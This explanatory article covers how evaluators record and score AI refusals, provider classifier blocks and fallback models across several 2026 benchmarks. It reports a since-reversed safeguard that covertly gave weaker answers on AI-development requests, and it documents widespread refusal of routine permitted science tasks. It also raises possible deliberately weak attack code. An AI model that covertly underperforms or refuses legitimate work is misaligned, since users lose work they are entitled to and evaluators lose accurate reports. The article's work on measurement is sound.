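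The total is close to the judge's 200, but the estimate of missed refusals is quite uncertain. Five in 100 is compatible with a true rate of about 2% to 11%, or 17 to 89 missed refusals. The equivalent range for the flagged responses is narrower, at about 165 to 189, so extra labelling effort should go to the responses that the judge didn't flag. The evaluator should also repeat the exercise for each system, because refusals vary so much in style that a judge may work well on one model and badly on another.

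### A full example: BioSecBench-Refusal

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) combined machine signals with a judge model. The benchmark, released in July 2026, has 107 biology tasks for agents. The 61 "Routine" tasks come from published research. One asks for molecules that bind a cobra toxin, which a scientist might want for an antivenom. The 46 "Red-Team" tasks are fictional and conceal a hazard, for example in an attached sequence file that describes a toxin. The team ran every task three times on each of 16 combinations of model and harness, for 5,136 runs.

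The harness saved the complete transcript of each run, including tool calls and their outputs. Fixed rules then picked out provider blocks and harness errors. The rules identified a block by the `refusal` stop reason for Claude models and by a set phrase for models from OpenAI and xAI, such as xAI's "Content violates usage guidelines". A judge model then read the remaining transcripts in full and labelled those in which the model itself had declined.

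When a provider blocks a run, the model can't decide for itself whether to decline the task. The provider blocked 40% of the Routine runs for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and the model itself declined only 4%. That 4% is about 7% of the runs that got past the filter, and the model might also have declined many of the blocked ones.

In a second version of the test, the team asked the agent to judge whether to accept a task instead of doing it. GPT-5.5 in the Pi harness then declined 20% of Routine tasks itself, while the provider again blocked 40%. Someone logging only the total would see more refusals and might conclude that the provider's filter had become stricter.

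Across the 16 combinations, total refusal rates ran from 7% to 74% on Routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on Red-Team tasks. Provider blocks outnumbered model refusals in most combinations. Systems that refused many Routine tasks also refused many Red-Team tasks (correlation 0.91). Wintermute and colleagues attribute this to filters that react to the wording of a request rather than the biology behind it.

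The sorting method has some weak points. Only 4,627 runs produced a scored verdict, and the team counted runs with no usable output as "not blocked", which is like storing "false" for "not measured". About 10% of runs were missing, so if they were spread evenly, a reported refusal rate of 40% would be about 44% of the usable runs. The paper also lists no sign for identifying a block by Google, the fourth provider, so the team may have undercounted blocks for the Gemini models. And if Bricken and colleagues are right that some model refusals carry the `refusal` stop reason, the team's rules will have counted some of Claude's own refusals as provider blocks.

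### Refusals in the middle of an analysis

Timing is another clue to the cause. LatchBio, which helped build BioSecBench-Refusal, ran Fable 5.1 through all its benchmarks in September 2026 and collected 10,552 transcripts. The system refused all the long tasks and answered only seven of 100 on TxBench-PP, a drug-discovery benchmark. The wide gap between Pi and Claude Code described earlier came from SpatialBench-Verified, where the two harnesses differed most.

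On the biosecurity benchmarks, most refusals came almost immediately, which suggests the classifier reacted to the request itself. On the other benchmarks, most came after the agent had begun its analysis. In the median case of this later kind, the agent had run four commands and written about 1,900 tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words). A harness that checks only the first response would count all the tasks with these later refusals as attempted.

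LatchBio infers that the agent's contact with the raw data triggered the later refusals, and reports that the agent had opened an .h5ad file, a format for gene-expression data, in 40% of them. The inference is plausible because the classifier reads tool outputs as well as the user's request. But the 40% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often the agent opened such files in runs that finished normally. A log that records the last material the agent read before each block would allow that comparison.

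These refusals also make it harder to tell a declined task from an attempt, because the agent did real work before it was stopped. The outcome is still a classifier block, since the agent never had the chance to finish. The log should record how far the agent got. Any files it left on the test machine should not go to the grader as if they were a finished answer.

### Silently weakened answers

All these methods depend on a block leaving some trace. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, one of its safeguards was designed to leave none. It covered requests for help with frontier AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models or designing specialised chips. According to the original system card, quoted in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026), this safeguard would "not be visible to the user" and no other model would take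 over.

Instead, Fable 5 would give a weaker answer. The system card named three techniques: changing the prompt, adding a steering vector to the model's activations, and fine-tuning a small number of parameters. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

An evaluator had no way to tell such an answer from a failure caused by lack of competence. The log would show a normal stop reason, the requested model's name and a real attempt that the grader marked as wrong. Although the safeguard affected a low share of traffic, it could have affected a much larger share of a benchmark on training large models, which consists mainly of the requests it targeted. The benchmark score could therefore have fallen substantially without any visible refusals.

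Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that many critics also made the broader objection that a tool should either do what a user asks or admit that it won't. The open-model researcher Nathan Lambert called the policy "anti-science".

Anthropic quickly agreed to make the safeguard visible. It announced the change late on 10 June, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. In statements reproduced in Willison (2026), *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, the company said that flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 and that the API would return a reason for each refusal. Anthropic said it had hidden the original safeguard because people can probe visible ones for weaknesses, so those take longer to make robust,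 while hidden ones could be narrower and cause fewer false alarms. It called this choice "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. The system card's changelog records the new safeguard on 11 June.

Scores from the first days after launch may therefore need rechecking if the tasks involved AI development. An evaluator can rerun the tasks to see which now produce a `frontier_llm` refusal. This gives only a rough guide to which tasks were affected in June, because Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives as it refined the classifiers. If the system now scores well on tasks that it failed in June and that no classifier now blocks, that would be stronger evidence that those tasks were affected, though chance and other updates could also explain the improvement.

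Logs cannot rule out a safeguard that the developer has not disclosed. At best, an evaluator can record which safeguards the developer had disclosed by the day of the run.

### A sample log record

The record below is for an imaginary task in which an agent analyses human gene-expression data. A classifier blocks Fable 5 at the fifth step, and Opus 4.8 finishes the work. The exact time is worth keeping because classifiers can change within a day. A writer at Understanding AI asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" on 10 June and was downgraded to the weaker model, but soon afterwards got a normal answer to the same question.

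| Field | Sample value | Why keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Run, task and trial | Run 14, task 32, trial 2 of 3 | Links repeated trials |
| Start time | 12 November 2026, 09:40 UTC | Classifiers change under the same model name |
| Requested model and settings | Claude Fable 5, high effort | Identifies the system under test |
| Access route | Anthropic's API, no streaming | Affects what happens after a block |
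| Harness and version | Inspect 0.3.287 | Versions differ in how they report refusals |
| Full prompt and tool descriptions | Saved file | The classifier examines these too |
| Fallback and retry settings | Opus 4.8, no retries | Needed to reproduce the result |
| Disclosed safeguards | System card, version of 25 June | Shows what was known about hidden limits |
| Final stop reason | `end_turn` | Looks normal because Opus finished |
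| Place of the block | Step 5, before any output | Separates instant blocks from later ones |
| Refusal category | `bio`, from the `trigger` field | Shows which policy applied |
| Work before the block | 4 commands, 1,900 output tokens | Shows how far the agent got |
| Last material read | Gene-expression file | May have set off the classifier |
| Every attempt | Two at step 5 (Fable 5, then Opus 4.8), one at each other step | Reveals refusals hidden by retries |
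| Model behind each step | Fable 5 for steps 1–4, Opus 4.8 for steps 5–9 | Credits the right model |
| Sticky turns | Steps 6–9 | These steps have no refusal marker |
| Technical errors | None | Keeps faults apart from refusals |
| Request and response IDs | Saved list | Lets the provider trace a request |
| Raw responses and transcript | Saved files | Allows someone to relabel the task later |
| Text detector and verdict | Judge model, version 2: no refusal | Makes its errors traceable |
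| Human label | Not sampled | Differs from "no refusal" |
| Outcome label | Answered by a fallback model | Decides how the task counts |
| All causes | Classifier block | A task can have several |
| Grader and result | Software test: correct | Stays separate from the outcome label |
| Grader refusal | Not applicable | A model grader can also refuse |

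## Four ways to count a declined task, and what each did to one model's scores

Once every task in the log has a label, evaluators use four main rules to score the declined ones: count them as failures, drop them from the denominator, run them again, or let a fallback model answer. Testers applied all four to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. On one science benchmark, the model ranked second or 94th depending on the rule.

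### The rules applied to 200 tasks

Suppose a benchmark has N = 200 tasks. System A gets C = 120 right and W = 30 wrong, abstains on K = 10, and has S = 40 blocked by a classifier. System B attempts all 200 and gets 130 right, so it scores 65% under every rule.

| Rule | Formula | System A | Which system leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count declined tasks as failures | C / N | 120/200 = 60% | B |
| Drop all declined tasks | C / (C + W) | 120/150 = 80% | A |
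| Drop only safety refusals | C / (N − S) | 120/160 = 75% | A |
| Run declined tasks again | (C + X) / N | 129/200 = 64.5% | B |
| Let a fallback model answer | (C + F) / N | 146/200 = 73% | A |

X is the number of declined tasks that System A solves when the evaluator runs them again. The table uses a hypothetical case in which 12 of the 40 blocked tasks get past the classifier on the second try and the system solves nine of them. F is the number of blocked tasks that the fallback model solves, here 26. System A trails System B by five points in the first row and leads by 15 in the second, even though System A's first run is the same in every row.

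If declined tasks count as failures, the score is the share of all tasks solved, so a system can't raise it by declining hard ones. This is the right number for someone who will use System A on its own, but 60% is a misleading measure of what the model can do. The score also depends heavily on the benchmark's mix of subjects. If the 40 blocked tasks were about biology, and the tester replaced them with accounting tasks that the system solved as often as the unblocked ones, the same system would score 75%.

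Dropping only the safety refusals also gives 75%, for the same reason. The fraction 120/160 equals the score System A would get on all 200 tasks if it solved 30 of the 40 blocked ones. Nobody has observed it solving them, and the assumption that it would is poor if the classifier tends to block harder tasks. Dropping the abstentions as well gives 80%, the score on attempted tasks. A system can raise this score by giving up more often. If System A had also abstained on the 30 tasks it got wrong, it would score 100% with no more correct answers than before.

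Running a task again makes most sense when the refusal is partly random. If a filter blocks a task half the time, independently on each try, four tries get about 94% of such tasks through (1 − 0.5⁴). The resulting score reflects what a user willing to retry could get. But unless the evaluator also reports the number of tries, a system that blocks half its tasks at first looks almost the same as one that never blocks any. Reruns change little when the filter reacts to fixed wording. Reruns can also unfairly help a system on long tasks, because an agent that made a serious mistake before the block gets to start over.

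The fallback score measures the combined performance of two models. In the example, System A would overtake System B if the second model solved just 11 of the 40 blocked tasks, so even a fairly weak fallback would be enough. The score is fair to a buyer who will receive both models, but it misleads a reader who sees 73% beside the first model's name and assumes that model achieved the score alone.

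### Refusals in three published benchmarks

*PentestEval* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested the ability of nine language models on 346 tasks from penetration testing, in which specialists attack a computer system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. A few responses to the tasks that asked for attack code were explicit safety refusals. The team recorded these separately and did not count them as failures of capability.

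There were so few refusals that this choice probably changed the scores very little, but it helps to interpret one odd result. Claude 3.7 scored best of the nine models at finding weaknesses and at filtering out irrelevant ones, but only 11% of the attacks it wrote worked, tying it for last with the much older GPT-3.5-turbo. Explicit refusals can't explain this because they don't count as failures, but deliberately weak code might.

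*Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) focuses more on what a security team gets for its money. Part of the study used Cybench, a set of 39 hacking challenges in which an agent has to find a hidden string of text. The researchers ran each challenge three times, for 117 runs per model. They counted refusals as failures in the score and reported the number of refusals beside it. Readers can use both numbers to calculate the score on attempted runs, shown in the last column below.

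| Model | Score on all runs | Runs marked as refusals | Score on attempted runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 94.1% | 7 | 100% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 86.4% | 0 | 86.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 79.5% | 10 | 86.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.8% | 39 | 98.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.4% | 106 | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0% | 117 | None (0/0) |

The ranking changes here as it did in the invented example. Luna leads Terra by 14 points on all runs and trails it by 12 on attempted runs. Sol goes from near the bottom to joint first, based on 11 runs.

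Some of the perfect scores look too high, possibly because the refusal detector mislabels failures as refusals. It searches for phrases of apology, inability or policy, so a model that ends a failed run with "Sorry, I couldn't find the flag" can count as having refused. All seven of GPT-5.5's failures are labeled refusals, but the model averaged about 21 tool calls per run, so at least some may have been real attempts that failed. Sol's refusals are more plausible, since it averaged 1.4 tool calls and its 117 runs cost $1.55 in total. The detector can also cause failures, because the harness ends a run as soon as the detector flags a phrase.

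Kassianik and colleagues later ran Sol again, after their account had passed an identity check by OpenAI, the model's developer. Its score rose from 9.4% to 87.2%. This resembles the permission test described earlier and suggests that most of the original failures came from a rule. It also suggests that the original score on attempted runs was too high, since Sol went from 100% on 11 runs to 87% on 117. But Sol's score on a defensive benchmark fell from 91.4% to 78.8% in the same period, so something other than permission had probably changed too.

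The study treated technical failures the same way as refusals. Six runs of another model, MiniMax M3, ended in errors such as timeouts and stayed in the denominator. Kassianik and colleagues argue that the score should describe the model together with its provider. That suits a buyer but not a study of what the model can do. They recognise this when they call Fable 5's 0% "a policy-filter outcome" and say that it isn't evidence of zero ability.

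A refusal can also be the right response. *MemRiskBench* (Jiang, Yuan and Li, 2026) tests whether agents with long-term memory misuse what they have stored, for example by revealing one user's information to another. The benchmark has 120 scripted episodes, 24 for each of five risks. By default, an agent that refuses to act fails the episode. A second, "safety-aware" score counts a refusal as a pass for two of the five risks: leaks between users and violations of instructions such as "do not send this". Jiang and colleagues released both scores for every model and risk.

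Reporting both scores is useful because a model can fail a leak episode either by revealing private information, which is dangerous, or by refusing, which is merely unhelpful. The smallest of the five models passed only one of its 24 leak episodes under the default rule, and the second score shows whether the other 23 were mostly leaks or refusals. The second score shouldn't replace the first, because an agent that refused every request would score 0% under the default rule but would pass 48 of the 120 episodes, or 40%, under the other.

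### Blended scores from Artificial Analysis

The choice of rule mattered far more than usual for Fable 5. Artificial Analysis tested the model before its launch on 9 June 2026. Opus 4.8 answered whatever the safeguards blocked, and the firm published a single score for each test that combined both models' answers. Fable 5 came first on the firm's Intelligence Index, which combines ten benchmarks. It scored 64.9, about 5 points ahead of GPT-5.5, the highest-scoring model from any other company.

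One of the ten benchmarks is Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many academic fields. The fallback model, Opus 4.8, answered 9% of them. According to AI Safety Newsletter's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*, Fable 5 scored 53.3% and Opus 4.8 scored 45.7%. If Opus 4.8 answered every diverted question correctly, Fable 5's own answers earned only 44.3%, slightly less than Opus 4.8 scores alone. If Opus 4.8 answered them at its usual accuracy, it contributed about 4 points, and Fable 5 would score about 49% with refusals counted as failures and about 54% on the questions it attempted.

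Blending also shrinks the gap between a model and its own fallback. On the diverted questions, both entries in the ranking rest on answers from Opus 4.8, so neither can gain much on the other there. If d is the share of diverted tasks and L is Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 on the remaining tasks, then

overall lead = (1 − d) × L.

Fable 5's overall lead of 7.6 points, with d = 0.09, implies a lead of about 8.4 points on the questions it answered itself, assuming Opus 4.8 did equally well on the diverted questions in both runs. As d rises, the blended score moves towards Opus 4.8's score, and at d = 1 the test measures only Opus 4.8.

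The blended score is a reasonable choice for a firm that advises buyers, and Artificial Analysis named the fallback model and reported that it was used on about 8% of tasks. But developers who use Fable 5 through the API without the fallback will get worse results than the blended score implies, and the launch report doesn't include a score for Fable 5 without the fallback.

Artificial Analysis also suggested that Fable 5 could be larger than Anthropic's earlier public models, because it did very well on AA-Omniscience, the firm's test of factual knowledge, and among open models accuracy on this test tends to rise with size. However, 9% of the answers behind that score came from the fallback model, Opus 4.8. The conclusion probably still holds, because Opus 4.8 presumably knows less and would have lowered the score, but a score without the fallback would be better evidence.

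### Two scores from Vals AI

Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) explains that the firm turned on the fallback because the API refused so many requests, especially on biology and cybersecurity. The fallback mainly affected four benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, counting every refusal as a failure lowered Fable 5's overall Vals Index result only from 75.14% to 74.92%. Its GPQA Diamond score fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, which moved it from second place to 94th.

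Neither GPQA score is a good measure of what Fable 5 knows about science, but the two together come close to one. The difference between them, 37.62 points, is the share of all questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 answered correctly. Fable 5 must therefore have refused at least 37.6% of the questions. It can't have refused more than 44.4%, because it answered 55.56% correctly. So it attempted between 55.6% and 62.4% of the questions, and its score on those was at least

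55.56 / 62.38 ≈ 89%.

Fable 5 was right at least 89% of the time when it answered, so its 94th place could mislead readers into thinking that 93 models are better at science. However, that accuracy doesn't show how it would have done on the questions it refused. The second place is also misleading, because about two fifths of the correct answers behind it (37.62 of 93.18) came from Opus 4.8.

Publishing both versions was the better choice, since readers can use the score that suits them and calculate limits for the figures that weren't published. Including an attempt rate with each pair of scores would have made that calculation unnecessary. The main weakness is that Vals AI based its launch-day rankings on the blended version. For example, it ranked Fable 5 first, with 80.52%, on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests agents that work through a command line. 机器之心's *交白卷也排第一？* (2026), an article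 from a Chinese technology outlet, reports that about 20.9% of test cases on this benchmark fell back to Opus 4.8. If the rate was similar in Vals AI's run, Fable 5 itself may have earned as little as 60%.

### A first place with no answers

ProgramBench gives a system a program's documentation and its compiled code, which computers can run but people can hardly read. The system then tries to reconstruct how the program behaves, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *ProgramBench*. Fable 5 refused all 200 tasks. 机器之心 explains that rebuilding a program from its compiled form triggered the cybersecurity classifier, presumably because malware analysts do something similar.

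This result gives no information about Fable 5's ability, however the refusals are counted. If they count as failures, the score is 0%. If they are excluded, the score is 0/0, which is undefined. Reruns would probably be blocked too, and with a fallback the score would reflect only Opus 4.8's work. The 0% is especially uninformative on ProgramBench because the leading Claude, GPT and Gemini models also scored 0% when the benchmark came out, although they tried the tasks.

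The leaderboard nevertheless placed Fable 5 first, based on its results on other benchmarks. Under a title asking whether a blank exam paper can come top, an article in 机器之心 quotes critics who wanted a zero. The ranking can be defended as a forecast, and quite a plausible one, since Fable 5 led most other coding tests. But a leaderboard normally shows how systems did on its own tasks, and this one had no such evidence for Fable 5. A zero would at least have been true of the product. An entry with no score and the note "declined 200 of 200" would also have been true, without implying anything about the model.

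The note matters because a missing score can have other causes. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests of abstract reasoning, also published no verified result for Fable 5 in June. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the foundation declined to run its tests because Anthropic would have kept the foundation's secret questions for 30 days. The system never saw the tasks, so it could not have declined them.

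### Agents' Last Exam and a sum that doesn't add up

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of long professional tasks that experts drew from their own past work. The researchers look for tasks such as moving a running cheetah from one video into footage of a race, which involves tracking the animal, cutting it out and matching the colours. The benchmark has 1,490 tasks, 150 of them public.

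The evaluators ran Fable 5 in Claude Code, which records a switch to Opus 4.8 only as a separate event in the log. With the help of such events, they could divide the tasks into those that Fable 5 had done alone and those to which Opus 4.8 had contributed. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* gives these results:

| Tasks | Fable 5 | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 worked alone | 22.8% | 23.8% | 15.8% |
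| Opus 4.8 contributed | 17.6% | Not given | Not given |
| All | 22.0% | 24.0% | Not given |

The article also reports that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks. This doesn't fit the table. If 35% of the tasks went to Opus 4.8, the total should be

0.65 × 22.8 + 0.35 × 17.6 ≈ 21.0%,

and a total of 22.0% would require a diverted share of only about 15%. Rounding can't explain a gap that large.

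The split and the totals probably cover slightly different sets of tasks. If each task counts once, as passed or failed, then 22.8%, 23.8% and 15.8% correspond to 23, 24 and 16 passes out of 101 tasks, the smallest number that gives all three. The 17.6% fits nine passes out of 51. The two groups together have 152 tasks, of which 34% were diverted, and 32 passes, or 21.1%. The reported totals of 22.0% and 24.0% can't come from 152 tasks, but they are exactly 33 and 36 passes out of 150, which is the number of public tasks. The Executive Brief's *GPT-5.5 tops Agents' Last Exam with 24.0%* describes two versions of the leaderboard, one without the tasks that need commercial software or licensed data, so some variation in the task set would not be surprising.

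This is a reconstruction, and only the evaluators' own counts could confirm it. If it's right, the puzzling percentage point amounts to one or two tasks. The differences between the models are also small. GPT-5.5 beat Fable 5 by one task on the tasks that Fable 5 did alone, and that gap is too small to rank them.

Reruns may also have changed the results of a few tasks. According to a note on the leaderboard, which 机器之心 reproduces in Chinese, the evaluators reran any task that hit an outright access limit until it went through. They also warned that Anthropic might be supplying a weaker version of the model without notice, which reruns could not correct, so the score might be too low. That warning seems to refer to the concealed safeguard that Anthropic replaced within days of the launch. Rerunning a task removes interruptions that have nothing to do with ability, but it is expensive on this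 benchmark, where a Fable 5 run cost about $15.70 per task and a GPT-5.5 run about $3.80. Without a count of the reruns, readers also can't tell how often an ordinary user would have had to try again.

Splitting the tasks was still these evaluators' most informative choice. It gives a score for Fable 5 alone, a score for the tasks that involved both models, and a total for the product. The drop from 22.8% on the first group to 17.6% on the second doesn't by itself measure the effect of the safeguards, because the groups contain different tasks. GPT-5.5 scored 23.8% on the first group and 24.0% overall, which implies that it did about equally well on the diverted tasks, so they were probably no harder in general. Part of Fable 5's drop may therefore be due to the switch to a weaker model. With about 50 diverted tasks, however, the drop amounts to two or three passes and could easily be chance.

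### Why the average barely moved

When refusals counted as failures, Fable 5 lost 37.62 points on GPQA Diamond but only 0.22 on the Vals Index. An average dilutes a loss on any single test. In an index of 20 equally weighted tests, losing 37.62 points on one lowers the index by about 1.9 points, which a reader could easily miss.

Dilution can't be the whole explanation here, because 0.22 is far less than 1.9. Counting refusals as failures never raises a score, so no other test can have offset the loss on GPQA. The weight of GPQA in the index can therefore be at most

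0.22 / 37.62 ≈ 0.6%.

GPQA effectively isn't in the index. The index presumably consists of tasks that Fable 5's classifiers rarely block, such as legal, financial and ordinary programming work. The small change in the index therefore shows that refusals barely affect a customer with that mix of work, but it doesn't show how much they affect a biologist.

The same thing can happen inside a single benchmark. Soon after the launch, the US government ordered restrictions on Fable 5 and Anthropic withdrew it. When the model returned with added safeguards, the company Mercor repeated two of its tests of professional work. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back* reports that the score on APEX-Agents, which covers law, banking and consulting, slipped from 43.6% to 43.3%. On APEX-SWE, a two-part software engineering test, the average fell from 65.5% to 54.8%. The score on the integration part fell only from 61.33%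 to 59.33%, but the score on the observability part, where an agent finds faults from a running system's records, fell from 69.67% to 50.33%.

Fable 5 still came first on APEX-SWE, although Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) had reported a much larger margin in June. Mercor attributes the lost points to the added safeguards, but also remarks that the returned model seems to struggle with diagnosis, which is a different explanation. Searching a system's records for faults resembles security work, so a classifier may have blocked some of the tasks or passed them to a weaker model. The pass rate alone doesn't show whether this happened or the model lost skill. Counting the refusals and fallbacks in each part, before and after the model's return, would help to distinguish the two.

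## Comparing systems that declined different tasks

In the 200-task example, System A scores 80% on the 150 tasks it attempted and System B scores 65% on all 200. The tasks A declined were harder than average, at least for B, which solved 105 of the 150 tasks that A attempted (70%) but only 25 of the other 50 (50%). On the 150 tasks that both attempted, A's lead is 10 points, not 15.

Suppose that the 40 blocked tasks were all about biology, and that the evaluator recorded the subject of every task:

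| Tasks | Number | Solved by A | Solved by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, attempted by A | 20 | 12 | 11 |
| Biology, blocked for A | 40 | Unknown | 22 |
| Other subjects, attempted by A | 130 | 108 | 94 |
| Other subjects, A abstained | 10 | 0 | 3 |
| All | 200 | 120 | 130 |

### Missing at random and not at random

Statisticians would treat the 40 unknown results as missing data. They call results "missing at random" if, among tasks that look alike in the evaluator's records, the system would have done equally well on those it declined and those it attempted. Despite the name, the system doesn't have to decline tasks at random. If a classifier blocks two thirds of the biology tasks and nothing else, the missing results still meet the definition if the blocked biology tasks are no harder for the system than the other biology tasks.

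Results are missing not at random if a difference remains even among tasks that look alike. For example, the classifier may react to technical detail, and the more detailed biology tasks may also be harder. A's 12 out of 20 would then come from the easier tasks and overstate how well it would do on the rest. A's available results are not enough to determine which case applies, because that would require the missing results. Results missing because a system abstained are usually missing not at random, since a system that abstains sensibly does so on tasks it would probably fail.

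Real refusals cluster heavily by subject. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) tested Fable 5 and three other models on eight benchmarks. Fable 5 refused 222 of the 1,273 questions in one of them, MedQA, which is written in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Questions from Step 1, the basic-science part of the exam, made up 92.3% of the refused questions but only 45.1% of the answered ones. These shares imply that Fable 5 refused about 30% of the Step 1 questions and 3% of the others.

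On RareBench, which tests the diagnosis of rare diseases, Fable 5 refused 1,115 of 1,122 cases. Okonkwo and colleagues then resubmitted the refused cases with a more neutral prompt, and the system answered 104. It ranked the right disease first in 39.4% of these, while the other models did so in 21% to 28% of the whole benchmark. Okonkwo and colleagues warn that the 104 cases are a self-selected subset, and their breakdown by source suggests that it is an unusual one. One source, which consists mostly of severe inherited metabolic disorders in children, supplied 624 of the 1,115 refused cases but only two of the 104 answered ones. Another source, with only 82 cases, supplied 42 of the answered ones. (The paper presents the refusal rates behind this breakdown as results for the original prompt, but they add up to 1,011 refusals, the total for the neutral prompt.) The 39.4% is therefore very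 little evidence of how Fable 5 would do on the metabolic disorders.

### How a school test codes blank answers

School testing has long had a similar problem, because students leave questions blank for different reasons. PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds, codes a blank question as "omitted" if the student answered a later one, and marks it wrong. It codes an unbroken run of blanks at the end of a section as "not reached". Since 2015, PISA has scored students as if they had never received the unreached questions, whereas earlier rounds counted them as wrong. It also uses the number of unreached questions as background information when it estimates ability, so its estimates still distinguish slow students from fast ones.

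An omitted question resembles an abstention, since the student presumably read it and had no answer. A classifier block is closer to a question the student never reached. The analogy is imperfect because a student who leaves the end of a section blank may have given up, and a blocked agent may already have done hours of work.

Whether a timeout should count as a failure depends on the test. *BioSecBench-Surveillance* (2026), a benchmark in which agents analyse pathogen genomes, excludes refusals from the pass rate but counts timeouts as incorrect. The paper's reason is that experts using the right methods finish well within the limit, so a timeout suggests that the agent chose a wrong or slow method. This rule is sensible there but would be a poor one for a benchmark with a tight limit.

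### Scores on shared tasks

The simplest remedy is to compare systems only on tasks that all of them attempted. This gives A 80% and B 70%. The comparison is fair for those 150 tasks, but extending it to the whole benchmark requires assuming that A's lead would be about the same on the tasks it declined.

It also removes the penalty for A's abstentions. To compare ability, it is better to remove only the blocked tasks and keep the ten on which A abstained. A then scores 120/160 = 75% and B scores 108/160 = 67.5%, so A's lead falls to 7.5 points.

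Many published comparisons skip this matching step. Okonkwo and colleagues conclude that Fable 5 equals or beats the other models on every benchmark when refusals are excluded. But they compare Fable 5's accuracy on the questions it answered with the other models' accuracy on all questions. On MedQA, Fable 5 scored 96.6% on 1,051 questions, and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 96.0% on 1,273.

The paper's other figures show that GPT-5 could still be ahead. Fable 5 missed 258 questions in total, and all three other models answered 215 of these correctly. Only 36 of the 258 were wrong answers, so at least 179 of the 215 must have been refusals. GPT-5 therefore answered between 179 and 222 of the refused questions correctly, which puts its accuracy on the questions that Fable 5 answered somewhere between

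(1,222 − 222) / 1,051 ≈ 95.1% and (1,222 − 179) / 1,051 ≈ 99.2%.

Fable 5's 96.6% is within this range. The team could find out which system did better by using its own logs to score GPT-5 on the same 1,051 questions.

### Reweighting by task type

Shared tasks can have a very different mix of subjects from the full benchmark. Biology makes up 30% of the 200 tasks in the example but only 13% of the 150 that A attempted. Reweighting restores the original mix by giving each subject its full share and filling the gaps with the system's own success rate in that subject. A solved 12 of the 20 biology tasks it attempted (60%) and, counting abstentions as failures, 108 of the 140 others. Its estimated score is

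(60 × 0.60 + 108) / 200 = 144/200 = 72%,

which is seven points ahead of B.

This method assumes that the results are missing at random within each subject. B's results allow a partial check. B solved 11 of the 20 biology tasks that A attempted and 22 of the 40 that the classifier blocked for A, which is 55% in both cases. So the blocked tasks were no harder for B. They might still have been harder for A, if the two systems have different weaknesses, but a large gap between B's two success rates would have been a clear warning that the assumption was wrong.

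The estimate also rests on only 20 biology tasks, so each one A solved stands for three in the full benchmark. If A had solved 10 of them instead of 12, its estimate would drop from 72% to 69%. If the classifier blocks an entire subject, there are no results from that subject to reweight.

### Testing a version with lighter safeguards

An evaluator with access to a version of the system with fewer filters can run the 40 blocked tasks on it instead of estimating the missing results. This assumes that the two versions differ only in their safeguards, as Anthropic says Fable 5 and Mythos 5 do.

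It also helps to run some unblocked tasks on both versions. If the lighter version does much better or worse on them, the versions differ in some other way, and the lighter version's results on the blocked tasks aren't a good substitute. The retest of GPT-5.6 Sol needed this check because the model's defensive score fell while its hacking score rose.

When a model abstains, the evaluator can insist on an answer instead. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025) describes a second pass that uses a simpler prompt to make the model answer every question it had declined, so that its accuracy on the full set can be estimated. To check that the wording itself didn't change accuracy, the paper compares the prompts on questions the model answered under both. The two answers were both right or both wrong more than 90% of the time. This suggests that the wording had little effect, but the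 check can't cover questions the model answered only when compelled. Insisting also doesn't help when a classifier declined the task, because the classifier doesn't take instructions from the prompt.

### Worst-case bounds

Bounds require no assumption about the blocked tasks. The evaluator counts every blocked task first as failed and then as solved, which gives the lowest and highest scores that the system could have had without the blocks. With abstentions still counted as failures, A's bounds are

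120/200 = 60% and (120 + 40)/200 = 80%.

B's 65% falls between them, so the results alone don't show which system is better at the 200 tasks.

The evaluator can still report that A would need to solve ten of the 40 blocked tasks to tie with B and eleven to win. A solved 60% of the biology tasks it attempted, and B solved 55% of the blocked tasks, so it would be surprising if A solved fewer than ten. This is a judgement rather than a bound, but readers can see the figures behind it and disagree.

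The distance between the bounds equals the share of tasks blocked, here 20 points. The bounds can rank two systems only when one system's lowest possible score is above the other's highest. In the Cybench results of Kassianik and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 79.5% with 10 of its 117 runs marked as refusals, so it could have reached 88% at most. GPT-5.5 scored 94.1% even with its refusals counted as failures, so it ranks above Luna. GPT-5.6 Terra had 39 refusals and bounds of about 66% and 99%, so it could rank above or below either of them.

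Bounds are too wide to be useful when a system declines most of a benchmark. On RareBench, the bounds for how often Fable 5 ranks the right disease first would be 0.4% and 99.7%. The evaluator should then report that the benchmark didn't measure the system's ability and look for another way to test it.

### Science Prediction Universe: from last place to first

*Science Prediction Universe* (Tu, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) uses most of these methods. Agents receive a description of several laboratory experiments, such as 13 versions of a chemical reaction with different additives, and rank them by the outcome they expect. The score is a rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect order, −1 for a perfectly reversed one and 0 on average for random rankings. The team ran 13 configurations of models and settings once on each of 100 public tasks, for 1,300 official runs.

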